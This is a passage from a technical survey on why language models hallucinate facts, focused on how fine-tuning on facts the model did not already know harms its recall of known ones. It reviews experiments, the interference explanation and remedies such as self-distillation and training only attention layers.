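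A model can give the same wrong date every time without contradicting itself, so the result on size is weak evidence about accuracy. The fluctuations in exact answers are more relevant. Chang and colleagues found that models forget facts between exposures, which may explain some of these fluctuations, because the answer can then depend on when a checkpoint is saved. A falling training loss is therefore a poor guide to when a model can reliably recall a particular fact.

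### What changes in larger models

*KGHaluBench* can be used to compare the kinds of errors smaller and larger models make. Each model must write a 200-word overview of a randomly chosen entity and give three particular details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. A program checks whether the answer describes the right entity and, if it does, checks the three details. A missing detail counts as wrong, so the errors found in the second check include some omissions as well as false statements.

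Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91% for large proprietary models. The share of details that were wrong or missing differed less, at about 52% for the smaller models and 27% for the proprietary ones. When the proprietary models described the right thing, 39.74% of their answers had exactly one wrong or missing detail and about 41% had none.

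The method partly explains why details improve more slowly. A weak model passes the first check mainly for well-known entities, so the questions it gets about details are easier. A strong model also passes the check for obscure entities, whose details are harder, so the 25-point fall probably understates how much better the larger models are.

These groups differ in more than size. The smaller models are all open and the larger ones are proprietary, so their training data and later tuning also differ. The comparisons below are more informative.

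| Model | Declined to answer | Described the wrong thing | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.3% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |

The two Llama 3.1 models decline to answer at similar rates, and the larger one makes far fewer errors of both kinds, which is reasonable evidence that size helps. But Qwen2.5 describes the wrong thing twice as often as Llama 3.3, which is almost the same size. A model's training data and method can evidently matter as much as its size.

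The automatic checks are also imperfect, as the first agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the second 88%. The newest models compared date from August 2025, so current ones may do better, but distinguishing a wrong subject from a wrong detail is still useful for interpreting their errors.

### Where the under-training explanation holds

If Henrike Osterbaan's obituary is in the training text, under-training is a good explanation for a wrong birthplace. More exposures make the right answer more likely if the model is large enough and the wording varies. But under-training doesn't explain every error, because Hron and colleagues' best model still got some facts wrong after up to 200 passes over them.

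If no training text gives a person's birthplace, extra passes over the data may only turn the model's vague guess into a confident one, such as "Utrecht". It is therefore misleading to say that under-trained models hallucinate more without saying whether the facts were in the training data.

Training also changes what an error looks like. A very early checkpoint might repeat Osterbaan's name over and over, and a somewhat better one might describe a different Osterbaan. A strong model is more likely to correctly describe her as a Dutch hydrologist and get only the town wrong, which is the hardest of these errors for a reader to notice.

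## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A developer can put Henrike Osterbaan's birthplace in a fine-tuning example even if no pretraining text gives it. This fills one gap, but it may make the model worse at other questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the danger in a 2023 talk summarised by the technology news site The Decoder. He pictured a pretrained model as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning to read answers off the graph. Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo". If the graph contains the film, the model learns to look it up. Otherwise, the model learns to give a film title when it has nothing to look up, even though the example's answer is correct.

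Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may simply memorise that question and answer, which he thought harmless, or may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. The people who write the examples can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model knows. Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, which gives made-up answers low scores.

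He offered no experiments, and a reader objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT study, models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it. That doesn't refute the conjecture, since fine-tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if the unknown facts in it increase it. Testing the conjecture required varying the share of unknown facts while keeping everything else the same.

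### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is long out of date. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from the Wikidata database.

They asked the pretrained model each question using ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and sampled 16 more at a temperature of 0.5. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

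| Category | Sampling test | Example | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Film director, actor, musician, journalist |
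| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

About a third of the questions were labelled unknown. The model may have known some of these answers but failed to recall them, but the label predicts behaviour well. Whichever category the researchers fine-tuned the model on, it then answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

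### Slow to learn, and harmful once learned

Each fine-tuning set had 6,142 examples with the same mix of question types, and only the share of unknown examples varied between sets. Training ran for 50 passes, by which point the model could reproduce every answer in the set. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training examples, so the model had to answer them using knowledge from before fine-tuning.

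The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line model to the results after every pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

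The fit was good (R² = 0.86), though that figure is somewhat inflated because the results after successive passes of one run aren't independent. When half the examples in a set are unknown, the equation predicts that learning them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. For a set made up entirely of unknown examples, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. That drop of 11.7 points is larger than the 8.3 the equation predicts, so the loss seems to grow faster than linearly when the set contains no known examples.

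To check whether long training alone could explain the drop in accuracy, the researchers removed the unknown examples from each set and trained on the known ones for 50 passes. Accuracy then fell very little between the best stopping point and the fiftieth pass. With the unknown examples included, the drop was large, and it grew with their share of the set. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy.

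The model also got worse at answering seven types of question that weren't in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming who founded a company. The coefficients for these seven types were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0).

These results support Schulman's warning but not Goldberg's view that memorising an unknown answer is harmless. Accuracy fell as the model memorised such answers.

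Gekhman and colleagues also suggest two precautions. One is early stopping, or ending training when accuracy on the development questions peaks. This requires no extra work, but a model fine-tuned on many tasks at once may have a different best stopping point for each. The other is filtering out the unknown examples, which protects the model even if training runs long. Filtering takes a lot of computation, since the model had to generate more than 15 million answers to sort the whole question set. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta adopted the idea for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

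Early stopping works less well when every example is new to the model. The model trained only on unknown examples reached 37.5% accuracy at its best, about 6 points below the model trained on the best set. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on new invented people, its accuracy on the people it already knew dropped quickly, while it learned the new ones more slowly. Stopping that run early would have left most of the damage and little of the new knowledge. Mixing old examples back in helped only partly.

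### Partly known facts make better examples

Gekhman and colleagues trained on one category of facts at a time and found that the best-known facts were not the safest choice. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Fine-tuned on | All test questions | Highly known test questions | Maybe known test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
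| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

Training on maybe known facts gave the best overall result, almost entirely because the model got better at other maybe known facts. The researchers think a model needs practice on facts it is unsure of to handle such facts later. An example it already answers correctly under every prompt doesn't provide that practice. The training seems to improve recall without adding the facts themselves. The natural mixture did just as well with early stopping, so a developer who stops in time may not need to sort the examples.

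Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on only "maybe known" facts, then sorted all the facts again by how well each model knew them. Of the facts Qwen2 had known weakly, 31% moved to a better category, although none of them was in the training data. For LLaMA3 the share was 43%. Some of this movement is chance, because the sorting relies on random samples. The researchers checked for this by sorting the facts twice without training in between, and concluded that fine-tuning caused much of the change.

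Their results also weaken the idea that known facts are safe to train on. Of the 34,426 facts that Qwen2 had known well, 3,192 (9%) became weakly known or unknown, compared with only 1% in LLaMA3. The two models had the same training recipe, so the side effects of fine-tuning on familiar material can evidently vary widely between models.

### Does lower accuracy mean more hallucination?

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy and used it to draw conclusions about hallucination, by which they mean factual forgetting. They argue that if the model never knew the answer to a test question, it will still get it wrong whatever it is fine-tuned on, so any difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned versions must come from questions whose answers the original model knew.

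The paper's figures support this. When the model trained only on unknown examples, the later passes lowered its accuracy on highly known and maybe known questions, which took 13.6 points off its overall accuracy. Gains in the other two categories added back 1.9 points. Both numbers are calculated from the accuracy in each category and its share of the test. The scoring was imperfect because it required an exact match. Of 100 answers from the pretrained model that failed to match, ten were rewordings of the correct answer or were more or less specific than it. An error of that size can't explain a 40-point fall on highly known questions.

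But lower accuracy implied more hallucination only because the model never declined to answer. In another run, the researchers replaced the unknown answers in the half-unknown training set with "I don't know". The model then attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

The main experiment also can't test the original conjecture that a model becomes more willing to make things up. Every training example had a definite answer, so the model answered every question from the start and could not become more willing to answer. The experiment does show that the model lost access to facts it had known. Gekhman and colleagues interpret the damage to unrelated question types as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers. New facts that interfere with stored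 ones could produce the same result, and a 2026 study argues that they do.

### Copying the answers given to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to the conjecture, because they looked at questions the model couldn't answer anyway. During fine-tuning, a model can't easily connect an unfamiliar question to its answer. It can still lower its loss by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions in general. The best such guess is

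P* = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, answerᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. P* doesn't depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would drift towards P* as questions became less familiar.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in the other they were split evenly between B and C. Both models usually chose the right letter on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model guessed evenly among the four letters, and the second guessed B or C.

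The same thing happened with open questions from TriviaQA. As the questions became less familiar, a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said it more often. The researchers trained a third model on the same number of "I don't know" examples but assigned them to questions at random, and its refusals did not depend on how familiar a question was. So a model learns when to refuse only if the refusals in its training data are paired with questions it can't answer.

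Reinforcement learning didn't fix the problem by itself, although Goldberg had hoped it would. With a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or a refusal, the model guessed when it didn't know. When the researchers raised the reward for refusing to 0, it refused instead. This is expected, because under the second scheme answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model is more than 60% sure. Goldberg had suggested a reward that scored refusals between right and wrong answers, though he expected it to be hard to get right.

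Reward models have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. Models whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct rated unfamiliar answers as correct at test time, while those whose unfamiliar examples were all false rated such answers as false. A language model trained with the first kind of reward model would earn high rewards for inventing details about obscure subjects.

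This is the best evidence for the conjecture in its original form, though all of it comes from one small model. It also narrows the conjecture. Unfamiliar examples affect how a model answers questions about facts it hasn't learned, but they don't cause those gaps in its knowledge. A developer can change how the model answers such questions by changing the answers in the examples.

### Facts the model has seen, but not often enough

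In Schulman's picture a fact is either in the graph or not. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on facts the model has learned poorly can also do harm. They built two fine-tuning sets from questions about countries, sports and occupations. The answer was always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and the sets differed only in how famous the subjects were. For example, one set asked for the occupation of the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other for that of Edwin Wallock, a far more obscure actor. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail.

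With no fine-tuning, the model answered 20.1% of the test questions correctly. Fine-tuning on famous subjects raised this to 44.5%, and fine-tuning on obscure ones raised it to 37.4%. Obscure examples were still much better than none, which answers the objection about InstructGPT. Accuracy was about the same with either training set on the most popular fifth of test questions, but the gap widened as the questions became more obscure. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about little-known people may do better to fine-tune it on well-known ones.

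Real question sets gave similar results. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after training on the half of the examples most familiar to it, 55.6% after training on the other half and 58.8% after training on all of them. On two sets of short-answer questions, training on a random half of the examples worked nearly as well as training on the most popular half, so a moderate number of well-known examples seems to offset the obscure ones.

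Ghosal and colleagues explain this by a shortcut. Asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about the name, or it can attend only to the word "occupation" and give a common one. They analysed a transformer with a single layer and showed that each training example shifts its attention according to

change in attention to the name ∝ s − p

Here s measures how far the information stored under the name would move the prediction towards the right answer, and p measures the same for the wording of the question. If the model knows the person well, s is larger than p and attention to names grows. If it barely knows the person, p can be larger and attention to names shrinks. The wording is the same in every question of that type, so the shift also affects questions about people the model does know. The researchers found less attention to names in Llama-7B after training on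 obscure subjects, as this predicts.

They also simulated the whole process with a small model and artificial facts. The model had seen every fact in pretraining and could complete all of them in their original form, but fine-tuning on the rarest facts still gave worse results than fine-tuning on the most common ones. The gap narrowed with more pretraining and nearly closed when the facts were about equally common. A fact seen too rarely in pretraining can therefore cause errors in two ways. It is hard to recall, and fine-tuning on it also weakens recall of other facts.

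### Replications on newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model and listed this as a limitation. Researchers have since reproduced the main result on several open models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. Its accuracy ended at 95.8% when it was trained on the known examples alone.

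In the same study, the model was then fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers in which new facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out factual questions was 82.0% before fine-tuning and 79.5% after, a loss of about 2.5 points. Accuracy rose as high as 86.9% partway through some runs, and the study's reported loss of 7.4 points is measured from that peak. The large drops in the controlled experiments come from training sets in which at least half the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, so they shouldn't be taken as the usual effect of instruction tuning.

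In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on made-up people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They held some people back as unknown. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions, replacing the known people with unknown ones for one attribute, such as field of study. After three passes, accuracy on that attribute for people the model had known fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata fell too, but by less. Three passes is an ordinary length for fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't depend on the 50 passes used in the original study.

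Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of unknown examples matters less than how those examples are distributed across question types. Accuracy fell slowly at first as the unknown share grew, provided some known people remained among the questions about fields of study. When the researchers removed all the known people from those questions, even a small number of unknown examples did severe damage. This is discouraging for a company that adds a few hundred examples about its own product codes, because every example of that type would be new to the model. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training undid much of the harm. The researchers checked their key results on three other models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

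All these tests use short answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied filtering to ordinary instruction data with long answers, using Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B. They split each of 3,468 example answers into separate claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim, and sampled two replies to each question from the pretrained model. Qwen3 could consistently recall 79.4% of the claims. Another model then rewrote the answers to leave out the other claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

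They asked the fine-tuned Qwen3 model for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims when the model was trained on the original answers and 56.2% when it was trained on the rewritten ones, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 of the 500 requests. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims, calculated from these figures, fell by almost 80%, from about 9,000 to about 2,000.

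Becker and colleagues describe this as a more cautious policy rather than better knowledge, and say the model mostly refuses to answer about people for whom the ordinary model made things up. On a broader set of 500 subjects, many without a Wikipedia page, the gain was smaller, with support rising from 76.6% to 84.2%. The model also refused some questions about well-known subjects that it could have answered.

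## Why learning new facts damages old ones

Gekhman and colleagues showed that a model loses old facts as it learns new ones, but did not explain why. Researchers have offered three main explanations, and each implies that the model should lose different facts. In the earlier example, a water company fine-tuned a model on its engineers' biographies, and the model forgot Henrike Osterbaan's birthplace.

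The model may have learned to answer without relying on the knowledge it has stored, because every training example rewarded a definite answer. Training on any unknown fact has this effect, so the damage should be similar whatever the new facts are about.

Alternatively, the model may be short of storage. It has a fixed number of weights, so learning new facts may displace older ones. If so, the damage should affect facts of every kind and grow with the number of new facts.

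According to the interference account, a model represents similar names with similar patterns of numbers, so training it to link a Dutch engineer to Rotterdam also shifts its answer about a Dutch hydrologist with a similar name. If so, facts about people with similar names should be damaged most, and training on a company's list that identifies engineers by staff number instead of name should do little damage.

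More than one of these explanations could be true. Guy Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate them in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

### Which facts the model loses

Their basic experiment is the replication described earlier, in which Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights lost about 15 percentage points on held-out known facts, but only when the training data included unknown ones. The timing also suggests that the new facts caused the loss. The decline began after one or two passes through the data, once the model had learned the question format, and levelled off when it had learned the unknown facts.

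Models with 7 and 8 billion weights ended with 85–86% accuracy when trained with the unknown examples and 95–97% when trained without them. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less reliably. In the smallest model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

Leaving out unknown facts did not protect all of a model's old knowledge, though. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model correctly answered about 15–17% of questions about "weakly known" facts. After training on well-known facts alone, it correctly answered only 4–5%, compared with about 14% when the training included unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts makes harder ones less accessible.

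### A million places that don't exist

To test the three explanations, the researchers taught the model which country each fictional place was in. They named some places by combining pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both groups used the same question wording and the same real countries as answers.

The model learned all the new facts in every run, even the runs with a million facts. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places that weren't in the training data fell by 39 points (38 in one of the study's tables). With random identifiers, that accuracy fell by 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

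The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place's name with fragments of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's representation of each kind resembled its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

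| Names of the new places | Average similarity to real cities | Loss after learning 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that resemblance matters, because the order of the losses matches an order measured before training.

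The model stored a million random identifiers with little damage to old facts, even though random identifiers should take up at least as much room as name-like places. This is also evidence against the idea that new facts damage old ones because the model runs out of storage. But the model had about 1,500 weights for each new fact, so the test may not have come near its limit. When Hron and colleagues gave much smaller models more to memorise, the models made more errors about facts they had seen.

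A habit of answering indiscriminately doesn't explain the difference either, since training rewarded the same answers for both kinds of place, but a narrower habit might. A model that learned to name any country when it saw an odd, city-like name could do the same for a real city it knew less well, whereas training on identifiers wouldn't have this effect. This is plausible because Kang and colleagues found that models learn which answers go with unfamiliar questions.

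The type of answer made little difference. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 points when the answers were real countries, 38 when they were invented country names and 41 when they were random labels. With random identifiers as places, the loss was 4 points for all three types of answer.

*MixSD* (2026) attributes forgetting to training on text unlike the model's own output, which forces the model to imitate sequences to which it assigns low probability. A random label is a much less probable answer than "Greece", but training on it did hardly any extra harm, which is evidence against this explanation for the loss of facts. The explanation may work better for the loss of general abilities such as reasoning, which the study also covers.

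### How "Bergadena" changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network stores pairs. Each place has a list of numbers k, called its key, and each country has a list u. For every fact, the memory multiplies the country's list by the place's list to make a grid of numbers, then adds all the grids together:

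W = Σᵢ uᵢ kᵢᵀ

Here i runs over the stored facts. To find which country a place x is in, the memory gives each country y a score:

score(y, x) = u_y · W k_x = Σᵢ (u_y · uᵢ)(kᵢ · k_x)

The dot means multiplying the numbers at the same position in two lists and adding the results, which measures how much the lists overlap. Italy scores highest for Milan because the stored fact about Milan overlaps fully with both the question and the answer. Facts about other places also affect the scores because their keys overlap a little with Milan's.

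One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the grid by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where η is the learning rate, or the size of the step. The list ū is an average of all the countries' lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each country. The step therefore adds Greece and subtracts whatever the model was expecting. Applying the changed grid to Milan raises Greece's score there by

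η · [u_Greece · (u_Greece − ū)] · (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The part in square brackets depends only on the answer, so it is the same size for an identifier that the model finds equally unfamiliar. The last part is the overlap between the two names. If η is 0.1 and the bracketed part is 0.8, an overlap of 0.7 raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.056, and an overlap of 0.1 raises it by 0.008. The bracketed part shrinks towards zero as the model learns the new fact, which is consistent with the losses levelling off.

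One step this small won't make the model move Milan to Greece, but thousands might. New facts push towards different countries and partly cancel out. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that what remains grows with the square root of

S = number of new facts × average squared overlap with Milan

and that

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is Italy's lead over the next country before fine-tuning, d is the length of the lists, and g is a decreasing function. Facts with a small lead are easier to overturn, which would explain why fine-tuning damaged "maybe known" facts more.

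With the measured similarities, the formula wrongly predicts that the identifiers should do more damage than the name-like places. An average similarity of 0.45 gives a million identifiers an S of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places can't have an S above 10,000, even if every name matched Milan perfectly. But the identifiers did at most 4 points of damage, and the name-like places did 10.3. Much of the 0.45 may come from a component that all names share. That component would do little harm here, because the new answers were spread evenly over the countries and their effects through it would largely cancel.

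Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the account predicts the order of the losses, not their size. Their proof assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, which can't be true when there are a million places and a limited number of countries. It also treats the keys as fixed, but the model's representations of real places moved during training, by about 11% with name-like places and 5% with identifiers (measured as one minus the cosine similarity).

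### Hidden facts and erased facts

A shared component can do serious damage when the new answers are not spread evenly. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people and gave each group its own half of the possible answers, such as cities and employers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

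Recall of the second group's facts hardly changed. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones, then partly recovered, although those people never appeared in training again. After that it declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall only declined slowly.

Questions about the same attribute are worded alike, so the model represents them in partly the same way. Because all the new answers were in one half, training pushed every representation towards that half. Subtracting this common shift from the model's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

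The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the state specific to each person. The model needs that part to tell the new people apart, so training eventually reverses the shift. The slow decline instead comes from the gradual build-up of changes specific to each fact.

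Palit and colleagues repeated the test on the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model. When they fine-tuned it on invented people, its recall of real facts collapsed, recovered and then declined. When they fine-tuned it on real products whose makers it couldn't name, recall never recovered. The researchers think this is because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of maker, so the common shift remains useful. In both cases, removing the largest component of the change in each set of weights brought back most of the lost facts, though it lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random component of the same size brought back none.

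Much of what looks like factual forgetting can therefore be a failure of recall. Facts that come back without retraining must still have been stored, which is further evidence against the storage account. But this evidence comes from one small pretrained model, and the products differed from the invented people in more than one way.

The results also seem to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the type of answer made little difference. A likely reason is that Kaplan and colleagues included known facts with ordinary answers in their fine-tuning data, which could have held back a common shift, while Palit and colleagues used only new facts. This difference may also explain why Palit and colleagues saw a collapse so early, while Kaplan and colleagues saw accuracy fall only as the model learned the unknown facts.

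### Names, wording and attention

In the 2025 study of invented people by Dang and colleagues, described earlier, accuracy fell most on the attribute whose examples were all new. When that attribute was the birth year, accuracy on known people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on their death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%.

Overlap between names can't explain this difference, because both sets of questions were about the same people. The relevant overlap is probably between whole questions, including the attribute each one asks for. However, the training data still contained known death years, which would have protected that attribute.

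The researchers also tested whether damage spreads through similar wording or similar meaning. They trained a model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd. Accuracy then fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

That suggests a different reading of the Bergadena result. Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap semantic, but "Bergadena" has no meaning and only shares pieces of words with real names. Similar wording isn't enough to cause much damage by itself, since the questions about random identifiers were worded like the test questions and did little harm. In Dang and colleagues' data, the new people also shared surnames with the known ones, so both the names and the questions overlapped.

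The two studies differ more on where in the network the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues measured how much attention the model paid to a person's name when it began its answer. Attention fell along with accuracy as the share of unknown facts grew, much as Ghosal and colleagues' analysis predicts. A penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to what it was before training reduced the damage considerably.

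Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite in their small model, whose attention patterns stayed stable while it lost old facts. They also reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention. They therefore attribute the loss to changes in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and store many of the model's facts.

These findings can be reconciled. Each attention layer works on the output of earlier layers, so changes in the feed-forward layers can reduce attention to a name. A penalty on the attention layers' output also indirectly limits changes in the feed-forward layers, so its effect doesn't show that the damage begins in the attention layers.

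### Two ways to prevent the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tested which layers matter by training some and freezing the rest. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-weight model on real facts and includes self-distillation, their other remedy.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
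| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All layers, known facts only | none included | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. The model still learned the question format and correctly answered 94.6% of the known questions in its training data. This method suits a developer who wants to change how a model responds without adding facts. The study reports that training all the attention weights wasn't restrictive enough in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. To protect old facts in those models, the researchers had to train only one group of attention weights, such as those that compute the layer's output.

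For developers who do want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues adapted self-distillation, an older technique that keeps a model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then continued training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

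L_distill = average over tokens of τ² · Σᵥ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ)

L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. For each possible token v, pᵥ is the teacher's probability and qᵥ is the probability from the model in training. The sum is zero when the two are equal for every token and grows as they differ more. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ was 0.5, which concentrates both sets of probabilities more on the most likely tokens.

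The loss on held-out facts fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. The two parts of the formula conflict on the new facts because the teacher hasn't learned them. Raising λ to 1.5 protected old facts but slowed learning of new ones.

Self-distillation compares outputs on the fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't need a copy of the pretraining data. It can still protect facts about Milan. Similar names share representations, so limiting the change for Bergadena also limits the side effects on Milan.

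Four methods that restrict changes to the weights worked less well, with accuracy on held-out facts ending between 80.4% and 83.4%. They included a penalty for moving away from the saved weights and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Such methods limit the size of a change whether or not it alters the answer for Milan.

In the place-name test, self-distillation worked just as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. When it covered 76 random tokens instead, the loss stayed at about 10 points, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Limiting the loss apparently depends on preserving the ranking of the plausible answers, such as Italy ahead of Greece.

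### The test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the general instruction set. To check quality, they used another model to compare each answer with a reference answer and pick the better one.

| Training method | Answers preferred to the reference, after four passes | Accuracy on held-out facts, after five passes |
|---|---|---|
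| No fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The remedies seem to help here too, but the factual test had only 229 questions, and self-distillation led ordinary fine-tuning by about 13 of them. The quality test used 200 instructions, and the untrained model's score varied by two points between runs, so self-distillation's lead in quality may be due to chance.

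Accuracy on the facts peaked at 86.9% after three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, so stopping then would have avoided the loss. But answer quality was best after four passes, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%, so a developer who chose the stopping point by quality alone would have missed the drop.

### Questions the model never knew

The place-name experiments make interference the best supported of the three explanations for factual forgetting, at least in small models. Kaplan and colleagues report those experiments only for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and their largest model has 8 billion. Dang and colleagues reported damage by knowledge type in a model with 32 billion weights, but they didn't vary how closely new names resembled old ones.

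All these losses are on questions the model once answered correctly. Even if the habit of answering explains little of this forgetting, it may still cause many hallucinations on questions the model never knew the answers to.

Kang and colleagues' experiments are direct evidence for such a habit. It could also come from earlier training, because Zucchet and colleagues' model gave confident wrong details about people who weren't in its training data even before any fine-tuning.

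The place-name experiment could test the habit if researchers used a model that sometimes declines to answer. They would teach one copy about places with name-like labels and another about places labelled with random identifiers, then ask both about real places the model had never known. If both copies became equally likely to name a country instead of declining, interference between similar names couldn't explain the change.

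Self-distillation is unlikely to stop a model from guessing, because it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the teacher guesses "Utrecht" when asked about a hydrologist it has never encountered, the new model will probably guess too.

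## Models fine-tuned for science, medicine and company documents

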